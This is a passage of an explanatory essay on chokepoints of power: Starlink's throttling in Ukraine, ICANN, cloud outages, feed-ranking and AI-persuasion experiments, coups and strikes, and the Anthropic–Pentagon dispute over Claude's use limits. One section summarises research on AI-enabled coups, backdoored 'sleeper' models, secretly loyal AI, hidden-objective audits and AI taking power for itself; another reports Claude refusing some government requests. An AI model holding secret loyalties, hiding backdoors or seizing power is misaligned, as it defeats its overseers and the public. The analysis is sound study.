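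Sources still disagree about who chose that number. Musk admitted on 24 October that SpaceX had throttled Starlink in Ukraine, and said Ukraine had broken its terms by using a civilian service for attacks. He said the US government controlled any changes to Starshield. Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reported that President Trump denied making the decision, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reported that Musk made the decision. An analyst quoted by The Insider blamed the American customer, meaning the Pentagon.

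The timing suggests that politics played a part. On 13 October Zelensky had said that the Trump administration was threatening to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine ended its drone strikes on Russian oil refineries. Full speeds returned on 24 October, three days after Russia agreed to resume peace talks. But in November Zelensky told European leaders about new restrictions (Jewett, 2026, *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access*). More than 100 members of Congress demanded an explanation and the immediate return of the service, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US Congress presses Trump and Musk over Ukraine's loss of Starshield access*.

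If Musk made the decision, one person limited an army's weapons for more than a week. If the Pentagon made it, Starshield is more like the chip licences, where a company carries out a government's policy. The uncertainty lets both Musk and the Pentagon avoid blame.

### How far the rivals have come

Starlink had more than 9,000 working satellites at the end of 2025, about two-thirds of all active satellites. Its closest competitor, OneWeb, has roughly 600, according to the Kyiv Independent's *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*. Amazon had launched about 180 of its roughly 3,200 planned satellites by then. China is building two large networks, and the EU hopes to have about 290 satellites in service around 2030.

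Russia's version of Starlink, Rassvet, began with 16 satellites in low orbit, too few for continuous coverage because each one passes overhead in minutes. *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground* (Gutterman) explains that technical trouble in orbit and a shortage of ground terminals could leave Russia waiting for years. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia is nevertheless already using Rassvet over Ukraine, according to *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026).

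Rival satellite internet companies also need rockets, and SpaceX launches more than everyone else combined. OneWeb and Amazon have both paid SpaceX to launch their satellites. SpaceX therefore sells the main satellite internet service and is also one of the main launch providers for companies trying to replace it. It now owns an AI company as well.

Ukraine kept using Starlink after SpaceX's behaviour in 2022 because nothing comparable was available and the service mostly worked. The restrictions in 2026 have had more effect, with Ukraine finding workarounds and its NATO allies wanting systems of their own (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). Zelensky had already said that Ukraine was developing a similar network (Cawley, 2026, *Zelensky claims Ukraine is building 'something similar' to Starlink*). If the earlier holders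 of such power are a guide, SpaceX has shortened the time it will keep its own, probably by years rather than months.

The US government is the only actor that could quickly take the lever from SpaceX. It licenses the company's launches and radio frequencies, and had about $22 billion in contracts with it in 2025. But the government also depends on SpaceX. During a quarrel with Trump that year, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to orbit. The threat alarmed NASA's lawyers, though Musk soon withdrew it.

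### Why ICANN wouldn't delete Russia

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, coordinates the root zone, the list at the top of the domain name system. The root zone shows where to find the directory for each ending, such as .com or .ru. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke .ru and Russia's other endings.

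ICANN refused two days later. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that ICANN existed to make the internet work, "not for its coordination role to be used to stop it from working". The organisation that assigns internet addresses in Europe turned down a similar request.

ICANN's rules make it hard to use the internet's master list of domain endings against a country. ICANN takes its country codes from an international standard, so its staff don't have to decide what counts as a country. Changing who runs a country's domain ending normally requires support from within that country. ICANN staff prepare each change to the list, another company, Verisign, publishes it, and twelve independent organisations run the servers that hand out copies.

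Deleting .ru would also have harmed the wrong people. Russian providers could have kept using an old copy of the list, and a 2019 law had required them to prepare for that. Foreigners would have lost access to Russian sites, including independent ones, within about two days as their providers' stored copies expired. Other governments would then have had good reason to set up rival lists, which is the fragmentation Clayton and colleagues describe.

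An American order would be a harder test than a Ukrainian request, since ICANN has to obey US law. American victims of terrorism tried to seize Iran's .ir domain to collect damages, but an appeals court refused to allow it in 2016, partly because of the harm to everyone else who relied on the system. The ruling is encouraging, but no US president has yet tried to force ICANN to remove a country's domain.

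### Two outages and a fast recovery

Cloud hosting has fewer such protections. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS) interfered with each other and left a DNS record blank, so other software could no longer find an important database service in northern Virginia. More than a thousand companies had trouble, including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks. Engineers restored the record in less than three hours, but other AWS services did not clear their backlogs until about 15 hours after the outage began.

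On 18 November a configuration file at Cloudflare doubled in size and crashed the software that handles its customers' traffic. X and ChatGPT were among the sites that failed. Most traffic was flowing again in about three hours, and everything worked within six. Another Cloudflare fault on 5 December lasted 25 minutes.

Both companies could do serious damage within hours, and most people affected had never chosen to depend on them. But these were accidents, and engineers were trying to end them, as the grid staff were in Spain. A deliberate cut-off would last longer. A small site might be offline for roughly a month, as Parler was, but a bank with thousands of programs built around one cloud company's services could need a year or more to move.

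### Changing what people think

Cutting off communications can stop people from hearing something, but it can't make them believe anything in particular. Platforms and AI chatbots might be able to instill specific beliefs, and several large experiments have recently measured how well they do it.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. Some saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others saw more. Over ten days, feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about two and a half in the second. American attitudes had taken roughly three years to shift by two points. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation,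 so a company with full control of its feed could presumably do at least as much.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky favourably. Switching the other way had no similar effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The experiment found no measurable change in which party people supported.

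In earlier experiments in 2020, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and detected no change in their political attitudes. The results from X probably don't apply to all algorithms, since they depend on what a particular algorithm promotes, which an owner can change. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers at X, then called Twitter, had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000.

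Conversations with AI have larger effects on each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. A short conversation with a leading model moved opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, compared with about seven for a written message. Around 40% of the effect remained a month later. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at first, but nearly a third of its factual claims were inaccurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

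Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to shift. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about four points in 2024, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by about one and a half points. In Canada and Poland, the effects were closer to ten points.

These experiments paid people for their attention, which a campaign usually can't do. Suppose one voter in twenty has such a conversation, it shifts their opinion by ten points, and 40% of that shift lasts a month. The average shift across all voters is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.2 points, ignoring any response from the other side. That might matter in a very close election, but it is far from control of a population. A company whose chatbot people already consult every day could get their attention much more easily.

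The experiments also took place in countries where people could hear the other side. During Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and some areas could not receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) estimates that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. Silencing one rival can therefore influence people more than a great deal of persuasion, so Iran's list of approved services is more worrying than the blackout alone.

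### Four tests for communications

| Lever | Settings | Who can work it | How soon users can substitute | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National shutdown | Links on or off, or a list of approved users | A few officials, if telecom companies obey | Days for a few people with satellite terminals, hardly at all for most | The same government, or whoever overthrows it |
| Starlink | Where, which terminals and how fast | Musk and a few engineers, perhaps with the Pentagon | Weeks for slower links, years for a similar network | The US government |
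| Root of the domain name system | An ending is listed or not | ICANN and Verisign, against ICANN's own rules | Days inside the targeted country, longer outside | ICANN's members and US courts |
| Cloud hosting | An account is open or closed | A few managers | About a month for a small site, a year or more for a bank | Courts and regulators |
| Platform ranking | Many weights, a few of which matter most | The owner and some engineers | Minutes to leave, but friends stay behind | The owner, or regulators if they can detect a change |

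Of the levers in this section, Starlink is the one a very small group could most plausibly hold, at least while the US government tolerates it. Control over how a feed ranks posts is a weaker lever, but it is much easier to use unnoticed. A drone pilot knows at once when the connection drops, whereas the people in the X experiment could not tell that their feed was changing their priorities. Researchers could tell only by comparing thousands of users. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to its data.

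## How many people must cooperate for a lever to work, and does AI reduce the number?

Elon Musk reportedly ordered Starlink cut off near Kherson, but an engineer passed on the order and other staff deactivated the terminals. If they had all refused, he could have replaced them, though perhaps not before the battle ended. A decision made by seven votes at the Federal Reserve also depends on staff to carry it out. So the number of people who decide is usually much smaller than the number who must cooperate.

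### Why the few can govern the many

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, marvelled at "the easiness with which the many are governed by the few". He reasoned that because subjects could always overpower their rulers, rulers have nothing to rely on except opinion. He meant people's belief that the government is useful to them and their beliefs about who has a right to power and property. He wrote that even a sultan of Egypt who could drive his unarmed subjects like animals had to persuade his own guards.

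Hume thought fear alone couldn't keep a tyrant in power, because one man can overpower only a few people by himself. People fear a tyrant only if they expect others to obey him.

In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, the political scientist Gene Sharp (1990) built a theory of resistance on a similar idea. He argues that rulers need helpers, skills, money, perceived legitimacy and the means to punish people, and that all of these depend on cooperation that people can withdraw. He adds that rulers need more help the more closely they want to control a society. This fits the electricity cases, where a few hundred people could interrupt a grid but running one took thousands.

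Frightened or divided people often don't refuse to cooperate, which is a problem for Sharp's theory. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, points out that differences in pay, status, sex and ethnicity divide workers. Some have accepted favours from the regime or taken part in its repression, and many live better under it than their parents did. Employers can also usually replace workers who refuse. Sharp recognised part of the problem, writing that rulers can deal one by one with subjects who have no organisations of their own.

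Suppose an officer orders 100 guards to fire on a crowd. One guard will refuse whatever the others do, another will refuse if at least one guard already has, another if at least two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 refuse, one after another. But if the guard who needed to see one refusal needs to see two instead, the first guard refuses alone and the other 99 shoot. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example about rioters in 1978. The guards' opinions are almost the same in both cases, so knowing what people think of a ruler isn't enough to predict whether they will obey.

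### Coups and the need to guess who will win

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh applied this kind of reasoning to 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, reports that officers in Ghana told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They joined the side that seemed likely to win, partly to protect their own soldiers. Plotters therefore try to seize a broadcasting station early and announce that they have already won.

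During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Yeltsin's camp spread the story that troops were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their own soldiers would obey, called off an attack on the parliament building, and soon lost.

Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too quickly. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers seemed to be starting to favour them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Most Japanese officers considered his authority divine, so each could guess what the others would do. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station and made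 their announcement, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

In these cases, Hume's and Singh's explanations are more compatible than Singh's conclusions suggest, because a shared belief about who has the right to rule also helps each officer predict what the others will do. The number of people a plotter needs depends on those predictions, and a few battalions can be enough if everyone else stays in barracks.

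### Reagan and the air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981, nearly 12,300 members of the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization, an American union, went on strike for more pay, a shorter working week and better pensions. There was about one striker for every 19,000 Americans, an even smaller share of the population than Northern Ireland's power workers in 1974. Their work was a chokepoint because airliners can't safely use busy airspace without somebody to keep them apart. Their employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said the strike at first grounded about 35% of the country's 14,200 daily commercial flights.

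Federal law forbade the air traffic controllers to strike. *On This Day* (Robert, 2016) records that President Ronald Reagan told reporters he respected private workers' right to strike and had once led a strike as president of his own union. But he gave the controllers 48 hours to return to work. About 875 did, and the government fired some 11,400 others. The number of controllers, including trainees, fell from about 16,375 to about 4,200.

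The FAA had prepared for a strike. About 3,000 supervisors went back to directing aircraft, and the armed forces eventually lent about 800 controllers. Airlines had to cancel half their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. Controllers kept some aircraft up to 30 miles apart, and the smallest private planes faced the tightest limits.

With these changes, roughly 8,000 people, half the earlier number, handled most of the usual traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation carried out that August and September, put capacity at 75% to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike and concluded that the remaining staff could keep the system safe. Airlines were losing nearly $30 million a day, according to TIME's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*, but the strikers could no longer stop air travel.

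Replacing them took much longer. GAO's *Serious Problems Concerning the Air Traffic Control Work Force* (1986) reports that the number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400, and recovered only to about 9,300 by September 1985. Before the strike, a recruit took four or five years to qualify. The government then waived the minimum time trainees had to spend at each grade, which roughly halved the total, but only about half of the recruits passed the training. By 1986 air traffic had reached record levels, and the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that had examined the system soon after the strike, judged it less safe than before the walkout.

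The FAA had a full workforce again by 1992, eleven years after the strike, as its chief operating officer for air traffic told Congress (Krakowski (2008), in *Air Traffic Control Facility Staffing*). By then, almost 28,000 people had entered its screening programme.

The government could have recovered faster by rehiring strikers. GAO's *The Air Traffic Control Work Force Opposes Rehiring Fired Controllers* (1986) found that fired controllers who won their jobs back on appeal needed only four to six months to requalify, compared with about three years for a new recruit. More than 90% of the fired controllers it surveyed wanted to return. But about 60% of the existing workforce, and 69% of those hired since the strike, opposed rehiring any of them. President Bill Clinton lifted the ban on rehiring in August 1993. The government had accepted years of staff shortages rather than let a strike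 by its own employees succeed.

Unlike the strikers in Belfast, the American controllers had few allies. Their supervisors knew the job and filled in for them, airline pilots kept flying, and most of the public sided with Reagan.

A refusal works when the remaining people can't provide the minimum the ruler can tolerate. When air traffic controllers struck, Reagan could tolerate three-quarters of normal traffic for a while, and the supervisors could provide it. The outcome depended less on how many people struck than on how many other skilled people were willing to replace them.

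### What changes if AI can do the work

An air traffic controller works mostly with a screen and a radio. If an AI system could do the job safely, a government would no longer need 3,000 willing supervisors or eleven years to overcome a strike. It could run as many copies of the system as it had computers for, and the strike might fail within a day.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this reasoning to soldiers, officials and engineers in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Until now, even dictators have needed many other people to cooperate. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that need, each of which would take away different opportunities to refuse.

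The most direct way for AI to reduce the number of people who must cooperate is through "singular loyalty", in which a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that put his orders first. The replaced soldiers can no longer refuse to fire on a crowd, as many did in Egypt and Bangladesh, and the replaced officials can no longer delay orders, leak documents or resign in protest. Strikes also become much less effective once AI does the strikers' work. Singular loyalty can arise without a plan for a coup. During a military crisis, for example, developers might train robots to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict.

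AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve someone else. A chief executive might replace engineers with AI that obeys him, then have it make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. If those models helped design military systems, the loyalty could spread to an army's robots even if the army had tested them carefully. Engineers who might have reported the scheme, auditors who might have failed the model, and officers who might have declined to buy it would not know there was anything to object to.

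Researchers have built simple versions of such systems. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Forethought accepts that the deception demonstrated by April 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would have been very difficult at the time. It expects hiding a loyalty to become easier once AI does most of the work of developing AI, because fewer people will see what goes into a model.

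The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Weapons designers, hackers, lawyers and campaign strategists can now refuse to help a plotter, or warn others. Someone who alone controlled millions of expert AI systems wouldn't need their help. Even if no army had bought AI that was loyal to him, he could hack into an army's deployed robots, or use automated factories to build weapons before anyone noticed.

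The three can also reinforce one another. A company's leaders could use exclusive access to give models secret loyalties that less capable auditors would miss, and those models could then give everyone else worse advice.

A ruler might not need to break the law. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use their powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns examined for real offences while leaving allies alone. Until now, doing that on a large scale has required many investigators, any of whom could object.

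### What a leader would still need

AI can't repair a power line without a robot or a person. Davidson and his co-authors concede that robots need significant progress before they can match people at every physical task, although they cite an estimate that the running cost of a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1. Until robots can do this work, a leader with loyal AI would still depend on electricians, lorry drivers and chip factory workers. That dependence protects less against a coup that is over in a weekend than against a ruler who wants to govern for years.

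The problem of the 100 guards also changes if the guards are copies of one model with the same instructions and information. They don't have to wait for one another, and in most situations nearly all of them will obey or nearly all will refuse. A plotter who finds an order that one copy will accept has probably found one that they will all accept. But a fault that stops one copy, or a rival who learns how to hack it, could disable the whole force at once, which rarely happens to a human army.

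Hume's sultan would therefore still need to persuade the people who train, update and repair his guards, and those who run the guards' computers, though not the guards themselves. That might be a few dozen people instead of thousands. If AI took over their work too, the number could fall to nearly zero, and the sultan would have to hope that the systems were as loyal as they appeared. Forethought mentions that AI with goals of its own might help with a coup and later take power for itself.

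Suppliers and courts could also get in the way. A company can write limits into its contract with a government. The government can't change the contract on its own, but it can threaten the company or turn to a competitor. Courts can't enforce their rulings themselves, so they depend on officials to obey them. In 2025, for example, Treasury officials obeyed a judge's order to keep Elon Musk's team away from sensitive payment data. If AI replaced those officials and didn't obey such orders, courts would lose most of their power.

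The most promising response may therefore be to build AI that puts the law above any leader. Such a system could be a stronger check than people are, because it has no family for a dictator to threaten and doesn't need to know that others will refuse too. AI could then increase the number of people whose agreement a plotter needs.

It is hard for a law-abiding AI to decide what the law requires when a president and a court disagree. Forethought considers several answers and finds a problem with each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, that person gains too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may accept a loophole that no reasonable person would. Forethought recommends testing systems on a huge number of strange and controversial cases, which would help but wouldn't settle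 who is right in a real constitutional crisis. A law-abiding system also offers little protection against a leader who can change the law.

### Safeguards, and what has come of them

Forethought wants AI companies to train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties. Outside auditors should look for hidden goals, with access to a model's internal workings and training data. Several independent groups should share access to the strongest capabilities, so that no executive has them alone. In the armed forces, different officers should control different groups of robots, or using a large group should require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto an order. The robots should also have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. That switch would itself be a lever, so someone would have to keep plotters from capturing it.

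A 2025 experiment supports the advice about auditors' access. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. Three teams discovered the objective. The team that failed could talk to the model but couldn't inspect its internals or training data.

Buying military AI from several independent suppliers, as has been proposed, makes it less likely that most of an army is compromised but more likely that some of it is. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of delivering secretly loyal robots, independently of the others. An army with one supplier then has a 5% chance of being compromised. If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots, the chance that at least two of them are compromised is only about 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 14%. So having three suppliers reduces the danger only if a third of the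 force can't carry out a coup. The paper that makes the proposal also notes that some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because nobody else intervened, so the other robots would have to be ready to stop the disloyal ones.

The suppliers would also have to actually be independent. Three firms with equal sales have an HHI of about 3,300, but if they all use the same company's AI to design their robots, their effective HHI is 10,000, the same as a monopoly's. Forethought therefore recommends that different AI developers provide the systems that design and pilot the robots.

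In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that asks them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones, and the company can rewrite it.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts gave the Pentagon several suppliers, though their stated purpose was to speed up its adoption of AI. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of such risks from models they use internally. These summaries could help outsiders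 learn about a capability that only a few executives can use. None of these measures determines who may give orders to armed robots.

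## Which of these levers could AI companies and their leaders capture?

An AI company could gain power over other people by buying up something everyone needs, owning infrastructure others depend on, or selling a service its customers can't replace. AI companies have done some of each, mostly to make money, and not all of it has given them such power.

### Buying up memory chips

Phones, laptops and AI servers all need DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a processor works on it. The high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators is stacked DRAM. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed letters of intent in Seoul with the two largest DRAM makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. DIGITIMES reported that Altman wanted as many as 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month, and that both suppliers confirmed the figure. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*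 reports that analysts put that amount at roughly 40% of world supply.

OpenAI's announcement described 900,000 wafers a month as a production target for Samsung and SK Hynix, not as an order. Contrary Research cites a South Korean presidential adviser who spoke of 900,000 wafers "in 2029" and didn't say how many OpenAI would buy before then. If he meant the total for that year, the monthly figure would be 75,000. Samsung and SK Hynix together had capacity for about 1.3 million wafers a month in February 2026, so an order for 900,000 a month would have taken nearly 70% of it.

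The letters were also non-binding, so OpenAI did not have to buy any chips, and it is still unclear how much it has bought. But DRAM prices surged after the announcement, and in December 2025 Micron, the third big producer, said it would close Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer brand. The letters probably added to the rush to buy memory, though other AI companies were also buying heavily at the time.

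By December 2026, the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more this year than last, and sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

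That is a large effect on poorer phone buyers, but it isn't much of a lever, because the AI companies that placed the orders compete with one another and none of them can offer phone buyers cheap memory in return for something. A single company could do more damage to a rival by reserving memory it didn't need, because the rival's suppliers then couldn't finish its accelerators. It would have to keep paying for the surplus, as De Beers paid for its diamond stockpile. The memory makers would also have to agree, and they are safer with several large customers than with one. The Hunt brothers' hold on silver collapsed after an exchange restricted purchases, and Samsung, SK Hynix or the South Korean government could similarly ration memory.

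### Owning rockets, satellites and data centres

SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. xAI had bought the social network X the year before. Musk therefore controls a single company that launches most of the world's satellites, runs Starlink, decides how X ranks posts, and develops the AI model Grok.

A company that combines these businesses can win demands that it couldn't win by threatening to withdraw only one service. Suppose SpaceX makes a demand that would cost a small country's government $25 million. Losing Starlink would cost the government $20 million, and losing SpaceX's satellite launches would cost it $15 million. The government would refuse if SpaceX threatened to withdraw either one, but it would give in if SpaceX threatened to withdraw both, because it would then lose $35 million. In Clayton and colleagues' model, dominant countries gain from joining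 threats in the same way.

The combination also gives the US government, which already licenses SpaceX's launches, more ways to pressure Musk. Officials who disliked something on X could delay a rocket launch. Since August, the government has also been a bigger customer for Grok, which the Pentagon added to its AI portal along with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Musk's power over an army in Ukraine came from Starlink alone, and it is hard to tell whether owning the other businesses has made him freer to use that power or given him more to lose.

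The big cloud companies own far more computing power than SpaceX does. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

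Spending on this scale keeps most newcomers out, but it also makes the owners depend on their customers. A company that has promised to pay rent for 30 years needs customers to rent its computers for just as long. It can afford to drop a small customer, as Amazon dropped Parler, but if it threatened a large one, four rivals with expensive buildings to fill would want that customer's business. Data centres also can't be moved, so their owners depend on the local grid and are subject to the local government.

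### Two measurements of the same market

Suppliers of AI models may matter more, even though they own less. Akimitsu gives model usage an HHI, a measure of market concentration, of about 1,150. That is equivalent to about nine equal suppliers and below the 1,800 threshold above which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. But Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that three companies had 88% of business spending on language models: Anthropic with 40%, OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Those shares alone give an HHI of 2,770, equivalent to fewer than four equal suppliers.

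The two figures cover different customers. Akimitsu's figure comes from July 2026 on one routing platform, a service that lets developers use many companies' models through a single account, so it attracts people who like to switch. Large businesses more often sign a contract with one developer or use the models their cloud company offers.

Measured market concentration also depends on the unit. Routing platforms normally count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, while Menlo Ventures estimated spending. Suppose ten companies each process 100 million tokens, and one charges $10 per million while the other nine charge $0.20. Each company has 10% of the market by tokens, which gives an HHI of 1,000, but the expensive company has 85% by spending, which gives an HHI of about 7,200.

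Spending is probably the better guide to a supplier's leverage, since customers pay fifty times as much only if they think the cheap models can't do the job. But neither measurement shows how long a customer would need to replace its supplier. The US Defense Department learned in 2026 how long that would take in its own case.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a special version from March 2025. Anthropic's terms let the department use it for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

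In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change a model or shut it down after delivering it. SpaceX, by contrast, can disable any Starlink terminal.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws didn't anticipate, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would need to call the company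 in real time to get an exception. Michael thought this gave a private company a part in military decisions.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5pm on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created with saboteurs in mind, and stop it from working with the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because Hegseth was treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. He also said he had many other suppliers to choose from.

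Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Defense Department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Over the following days the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies cut off Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company feared it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

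The negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", but they didn't reach a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws against it. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks. In Washington, an appeals court refused to suspend the label under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than the risk of interfering with military supplies during a war.

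On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found that nothing in the law Hegseth had cited let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, which left it arguing that it couldn't trust the company. But Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its own supplier, so even a complete victory in her court couldn't make the military keep using Claude.

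The appeals court upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. In one such incident, which the government cited in Lin's court, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had already criticised Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

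Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

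### Who gave way?

The department didn't wait for the courts. By September it was about to move all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, including in Maven, a system for analysing intelligence (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). It missed its target of the end of August because so many systems used Claude (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), but he had an interest in saying so.

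Anthropic kept the two restrictions and lost the department as a customer. The department took a little over seven months to switch to suppliers that didn't impose them. Under Clayton and colleagues' model, the power Anthropic got from Claude was limited to Claude's advantage over the next-best model. Hegseth evidently thought that advantage was worth less than unrestricted use.

The dispute didn't test the effect of a sudden cut-off, because Anthropic kept providing Claude while the department looked for replacements. Trump had threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it didn't cooperate, and the company couldn't have switched off the models it had already delivered. A company that runs its models on its own servers could cut off a customer in seconds, and seven months would then be a long time to wait for a replacement.

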